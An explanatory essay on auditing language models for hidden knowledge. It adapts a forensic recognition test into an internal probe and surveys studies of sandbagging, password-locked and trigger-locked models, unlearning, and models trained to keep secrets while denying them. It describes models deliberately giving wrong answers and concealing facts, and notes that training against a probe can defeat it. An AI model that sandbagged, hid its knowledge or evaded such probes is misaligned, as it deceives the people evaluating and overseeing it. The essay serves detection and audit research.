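A model that does badly on questions about a field may not know the answers, or it may know them and answer wrongly anyway, which researchers call sandbagging when it is deliberate. The wrong answers can look the same in both cases. Forensic psychologists have a similar problem with suspects who say they know nothing about a crime, and researchers have adapted one of their methods for language models.

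### The Concealed Information Test

The Concealed Information Test, which Ben-Shakhar (2012) reviews in *Current Research and Potential Applications of the Concealed Information Test*, checks whether a suspect recognises a detail of a crime that the police have kept secret. Suppose a thief stole a gold watch. An examiner asks a suspect what the thief took and reads out five items, including a gold watch, while measuring the suspect's skin conductance or breathing. All five items are equally plausible to an innocent person, but the thief recognises the watch and tends to respond more strongly to it.

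The examiner does not have to detect lying, which has no bodily response of its own. The risk to innocent people is also easy to calculate. An innocent suspect has a one-in-five chance of responding most strongly to the right item on each question, and would do so on all six questions about once in 15,600 tests.

In David Lykken's first experiment, the test detected 88% of the participants who had committed a mock crime and wrongly flagged none of the others. In two studies of real Israeli police cases, it missed 42% of guilty people and wrongly flagged 2% of innocent people in one, and missed 20% and wrongly flagged 5% in the other. Ben-Shakhar notes that the police used only about two questions per case, far fewer than he recommends.

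The test shows that someone recognises a detail, but Geven, Ben-Shakhar and colleagues (2019) stress in *It's a match!?* that it does not show where the memory came from. An innocent suspect who read about the gold watch in a newspaper may also respond to it.

### Reading recognition inside a model

*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) adapts this test in a method called Probe of Internal Recognition (PIR). The model receives a multiple-choice question, and the experimenter records its internal vector at the last token of each option. "Recognition" here means only that these vectors single out the right option.

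The experimenter first needs some questions that the model answers correctly when it has no reason to hide anything. For each question *q* in this set *K*, let *x<sub>q,c</sub>* be the vector for the correct option and *x̄<sub>q,decoys</sub>* the average vector for the decoys. The recognition direction is the average difference between them:

$$w = \frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{q \in K}\left(x_{q,c} - \bar{x}_{q,\text{decoys}}\right)$$

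For a new question, each option *j* gets the score

$$r_j = x_j \cdot w$$

and the option with the highest score is the one the model is taken to recognise.

Real vectors have thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Suppose there are two calibration questions. In the first, the correct option has the vector (3, 1) and the decoys average (1, 1), a difference of (2, 0). In the second, the vectors are (2, 3) and (0, 1), a difference of (2, 2). The average difference, *w*, is (2, 1). The experimenter now asks where Ida Holm was born:

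| Option | Vector | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Bergen | (3, 1) | 2 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 7 |
| Oslo | (1, 3) | 2 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 5 |
| Stavanger | (2, 0) | 2 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 4 |
| Tromsø | (0, 3) | 2 × 0 + 1 × 3 = 3 |

If the model answers "Oslo", the gap between the top score and the score of its answer is 7 − 5 = 2. If it answers "Bergen", the gap is zero. A large gap suggests that the model recognises one answer and gives another.

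Dingeto told eight models from five families to give answers they knew were wrong. The direction still identified the right option with 0.70 to 0.87 accuracy, depending on the model. On questions whose answers the models did not know, accuracy was 0.28 to 0.40, slightly above the chance level of 0.25. The signal was strongest in the middle layers, and ten calibration questions were enough to find a good direction.

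The method also worked when the concealment came from training. Accuracy was 0.85 for a model that Dingeto had trained to answer correctly only when a trigger was present, and 0.93 for one that other researchers had locked with a password. It was lower, at 0.63, for a model that imitated a weaker one.

Watching the model's output can work as well as the internal reading. On the password-locked model, the gap between scores reached 0.89 at separating hidden answers from unknown ones, where 0.5 is chance. A detector using only output probabilities reached 0.85, and the two combined reached 0.93. That model hid its answers by giving wrong ones with low confidence, which showed in its output probabilities. In a separate test with Gemma 2 9B, the output-based detector fell from 0.99 to 0.68 as the false answers became more confident, while the internal one stayed near 0.95.

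Dingeto tested whether Gemma 2 9B uses the recognition direction by adding that direction to the model's vectors at a wrong option. The model then chose that option with a probability of 0.189, compared with 0.005 for random directions. The direction therefore influences the answer, but adding it failed to make the model choose the wrong option about four times in five. A further experiment did not establish that the model needs the direction.

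A direction found with questions about hazardous fields identified correct options almost as well on general exam questions. It therefore resembles the general "known entity" direction in Gemma more than a hub for one person. It doesn't show where the model stores a fact or which other facts are stored nearby.

### What one reading is worth

These accuracies describe large sets of questions, and a single reading is much weaker evidence. Suppose it is a toss-up whether a model knows Holm's birthplace, and the method picks the right option 85% of the time for known facts and 30% of the time for unknown ones. If it picks Bergen, the probability that the model knows the answer rises to

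$$\frac{0.85}{0.85 + 0.30} \approx 74\%$$

If it picks another town, the probability falls to about 18%. An auditor should therefore test several facts about her. Five correct picks out of five would favour knowledge over ignorance by about 180 to 1, if the picks were independent.

If the decoys are Lima, Osaka and Cairo, the model could pick Bergen just because Holm's name looks Norwegian. The auditor should therefore use only Norwegian towns and ask the same question about invented people with similar names.

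### Conflicting verdicts on unlearned models

Dingeto also applied the method to models after unlearning, using questions from the WMDP benchmark of hazardous knowledge.

| Model | Unlearning method | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | 95% interval after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | RMU | 0.85 | 0.39 | 0.30–0.49 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RMU | 0.85 | 0.36 | 0.31–0.41 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | NPO | 0.85 | 0.38 | 0.33–0.44 |
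| Zephyr 7B | RMU | 0.91 | 0.46 | 0.39–0.52 |
| Zephyr 7B | NPO | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.44–0.58 |

For Gemma and Qwen, accuracy fell to about 0.35, the level for questions the models had never known. Dingeto treats this as evidence that the knowledge is gone rather than hidden.

Some facts may have survived even if the average is near that level. If accuracy were 0.85 on intact facts and 0.35 on erased ones, Gemma's result of 0.39 would mean that about 8% of the facts had survived, and the upper end of the interval would mean 28%. Either figure could be too high for an evaluator concerned about one dangerous fact.

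The J-Access audit by Song and colleagues gave a much less favourable verdict on RMU, finding remaining access in most of the models.

A second paper, *Do LLMs Really Forget?* by Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), conflicts more directly with Dingeto's results because it covers RMU and NPO on Zephyr 7B with questions from the same benchmark. The researchers trained a new output layer, or decoder, on 80% of the forgotten questions to produce answers from the unlearned model's internal vectors, then tested it on the rest. The decoder recovered substantial hazardous content from the RMU model, which had appeared free of it in multiple-choice tests and simple probes. It also recovered content from the NPO model, whose own answers revealed almost nothing.

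In a test on news articles, a model unlearned with NPO gave 2004 as the year of a stag party. A decoder reading one of the model's late layers gave the correct year, 2005.

Reisizadeh and colleagues show mathematically how this can happen. Suppose a fact shifts the internal vector in a direction that raises every word's score by the same amount, *c*. The probability of word *i*, which has score *s<sub>i</sub>*, stays the same:

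$$\frac{e^{s_i + c}}{\sum_j e^{s_j + c}} = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

The fact is then present in the vector but does not appear in the output. This proves that output alone cannot show that a fact has been erased, but it does not prove that unlearning methods usually hide facts this way.

| | PIR | J-Access | Trained decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | hazardous fields | invented authors | invented authors, news, hazardous biology |
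| What it looks for | a top score for the right option | part of an author's name | a correct answer in free text |
| Standard for absence | accuracy on questions the model never knew | a retain-only model | failure on answers kept out of the decoder's training |
| Verdict on RMU | gone or mostly gone | present in 83% of models | present |
| Verdict on NPO | gone in Qwen, partly present in Zephyr | present in 46% of models | present |

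Some of the disagreement probably comes from treating RMU as a single method, when its effect depends heavily on its settings. Song and colleagues used the Unlearning Depth Score to compare RMU models that had deep erasure with those that had shallow erasure. After retraining, none of the forgotten facts returned in the deep group, while 69.5% returned in the shallow group. Removal may have been more thorough in Dingeto's Gemma model than in the typical RMU model in the J-Access audit.

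The difference in material does not explain the conflict. Facts learned late in training, such as those about the invented authors, seem easier to erase, so we would expect J-Access to find less remaining knowledge than PIR, not more.

How the tests read the vectors may matter more. PIR reads them along one fixed direction, so it could fail on vectors that RMU has scrambled even if the information were still there. A trained decoder can adapt to the change. PIR still worked on a control test in the RMU model, but this does not rule out the problem, because RMU mainly disrupts the vectors for forgotten material.

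The same flexibility makes the decoder's success harder to interpret. The decoder was trained on most of the forgotten answers, so it could learn what answers in the field tend to look like and guess some of the others. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) notes that a probe's accuracy is evidence only when compared with the accuracy it would reach if the information were absent. Training the same decoder on a retain-only model would provide that comparison.

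### Readable, promptable and relearnable

The studies also use different definitions of erasure. Dingeto counts knowledge as erased if no prompt, password or trigger brings it back, even if further training might. Deeb and Roger use a stricter definition, which requires that the weights contain no information about the answer.

An auditor should therefore check separately whether a fact is readable in the model's present internal states, whether a prompt can recover it, and whether further training can, because the results can differ. Dingeto read the right options with an accuracy of 0.90 in a model with circuit breakers, a safeguard that disrupts harmful answers, and warns that such a model can appear to have unlearned the material to someone who only prompts it. Retraining can also restore facts that prompts no longer bring out, as it did in Deeb and Roger's tests.

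A high PIR score is good evidence that a model still holds the tested facts, if the score for unknown questions stays low. A low PIR score shows only that this method cannot currently read the facts. A high J-Access score is a warning about the model as a whole, not about any particular fact. Recovery by prompting matters most for a chatbot available only through a website, while all three questions matter for a model that anyone can download.

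### Models trained to keep a secret

An audit for hidden knowledge is easier to judge when researchers have planted the secret themselves. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three kinds of model to use a piece of information but deny having it:

- One gave hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without saying it.
- One followed an encoded instruction in the prompt, such as to reply in Polish, without revealing the instruction.
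- One answered as though the user were a woman, or in another version a man, while denying that it knew the user's gender.

The auditor was a smaller language model. It saw a question and the reply, usually with extra information from one of the methods under test. It had one guess at the word or the gender and five at the instruction. GPT-4 rated how close each of the five came to the real instruction, and only the best rating counted. The table covers questions that asked for the secret directly. It shows the percentage of correct guesses for the word and gender, and the average rating out of 100 for the instruction.

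| Extra information for the auditor | Secret word | Hidden instruction | User's gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1 | 13.4 | 50.5 |
| Top tokens from the logit lens | 4.1 | 21.4 | 66.2 |
| Tokens with input vectors most like the internal state | 2.8 | 52.2 | 57.9 |
| Descriptions of sparse-autoencoder features | 1.4 | 26.3 | 87.0 |
| The model's continuation of a reply begun for it | 4.3 | 95.9 | 95.5 |
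| Text the model wrote in the user's place | 7.2 | 96.8 | 97.7 |

No internal method was best for every secret, and the last two methods, which use only the model's text, beat all the internal ones. An auditor who can access a model's internals should therefore still try unusual prompts.

The secret word was hard to find because the model could refuse a direct question without using the word internally. When the model was asked for hints instead, the auditor guessed correctly 42% of the time from the reply alone and 84% of the time with the logit lens. An internal reading can miss knowledge that the model is not using. PIR may partly avoid this problem because it shows the model the answer.

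Planted secrets can also make an audit seem more effective than it is. In an earlier version of their experiment, Cywiński and colleagues did not mix unrelated conversations into the training for the word and gender models. The secrets left such strong traces that internal methods became unrealistically effective at finding the word. Tests with invented people could have the same flaw if a model's last stage of training covers little else.

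*Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) later improved the internal readings by training language models to take another model's internal vectors as input and answer questions about them. This method needs no list of candidates. On the same secret-keeping models, it identified the secret word only 21% of the time, up from 4% for the best earlier internal method. On the hidden instruction, it scored 59%, up from 52%.

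Some models hide knowledge that researchers did not plant. Chinese developers train their models to censor topics such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) asked such models 90 questions and checked the replies against more than 1,500 facts from an uncensored model. Over ten replies per question, one of the Qwen3 models gave 26% of the facts. After training on general examples of honesty, it gave 73%. None of those examples were about the censored topics, so the model must already have had the additional facts.

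The censored models could also often identify their own false replies, and did so almost as well as an uncensored model when Casademunt and colleagues presented the replies as another model's work. However, no method eliminated false replies, and training a model against a probe can make the probe fail.

### The candidate answer has to come from somewhere

Like the probe in *Inside-Out*, PIR needs the right answer among its options. Dingeto extended the method to open questions by using the model's own answers as the options. On general-knowledge questions, it picked the right answer with an accuracy of 0.71, against 0.42 by chance. That figure covers only questions the model had answered both correctly and incorrectly, so repeated questioning had already produced the right answer.

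Police in Japan have the same difficulty when they use the test to find out something they don't know, such as where a suspect hid a weapon. Laboratory studies suggest that the test can do this to a degree. In one experiment that Ben-Shakhar describes, it detected 10 of 12 people who knew about a planned attack, with no false alarms, but identified only 21 of the 36 details they knew.

Examiners also need some prior knowledge to narrow the options, as Wolsink, Meijer and colleagues (2024) note in *The concealed information test with a continuously moving stimulus*. They replaced the list of options with a dot moving along a road on a map. Searching the quarter of the road around the dot's position at a person's strongest skin response would have found the target for about 45% of the informed participants.

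An auditor could narrow down Holm's birthplace in a similar way, by dividing the map into four regions, then dividing the chosen region into four, and so on. Five rounds would distinguish 1,024 places. If each round were right 85% of the time, all five would be right only about 44% of the time. The auditor would also have to know to ask about a birthplace.

It is difficult to tell whether a model is hiding anything without a topic to ask about. In *Seamless Deception*, Ashok, Armstrong and May (2026) tried to detect whether models were concealing a topic, but not which topic, from stories the models wrote on unrelated subjects. Their classifiers recognised models trained to conceal a topic with 98% accuracy, partly because the training had made the models' writing more repetitive. The classifiers did no better than chance on models with 70 billion parameters or more that had only been told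 to conceal something.

PIR therefore needs an existing list of entries to check. For Holm, the entries could come from her own records, repeated questioning before the erasure, or a search of the company's training data.
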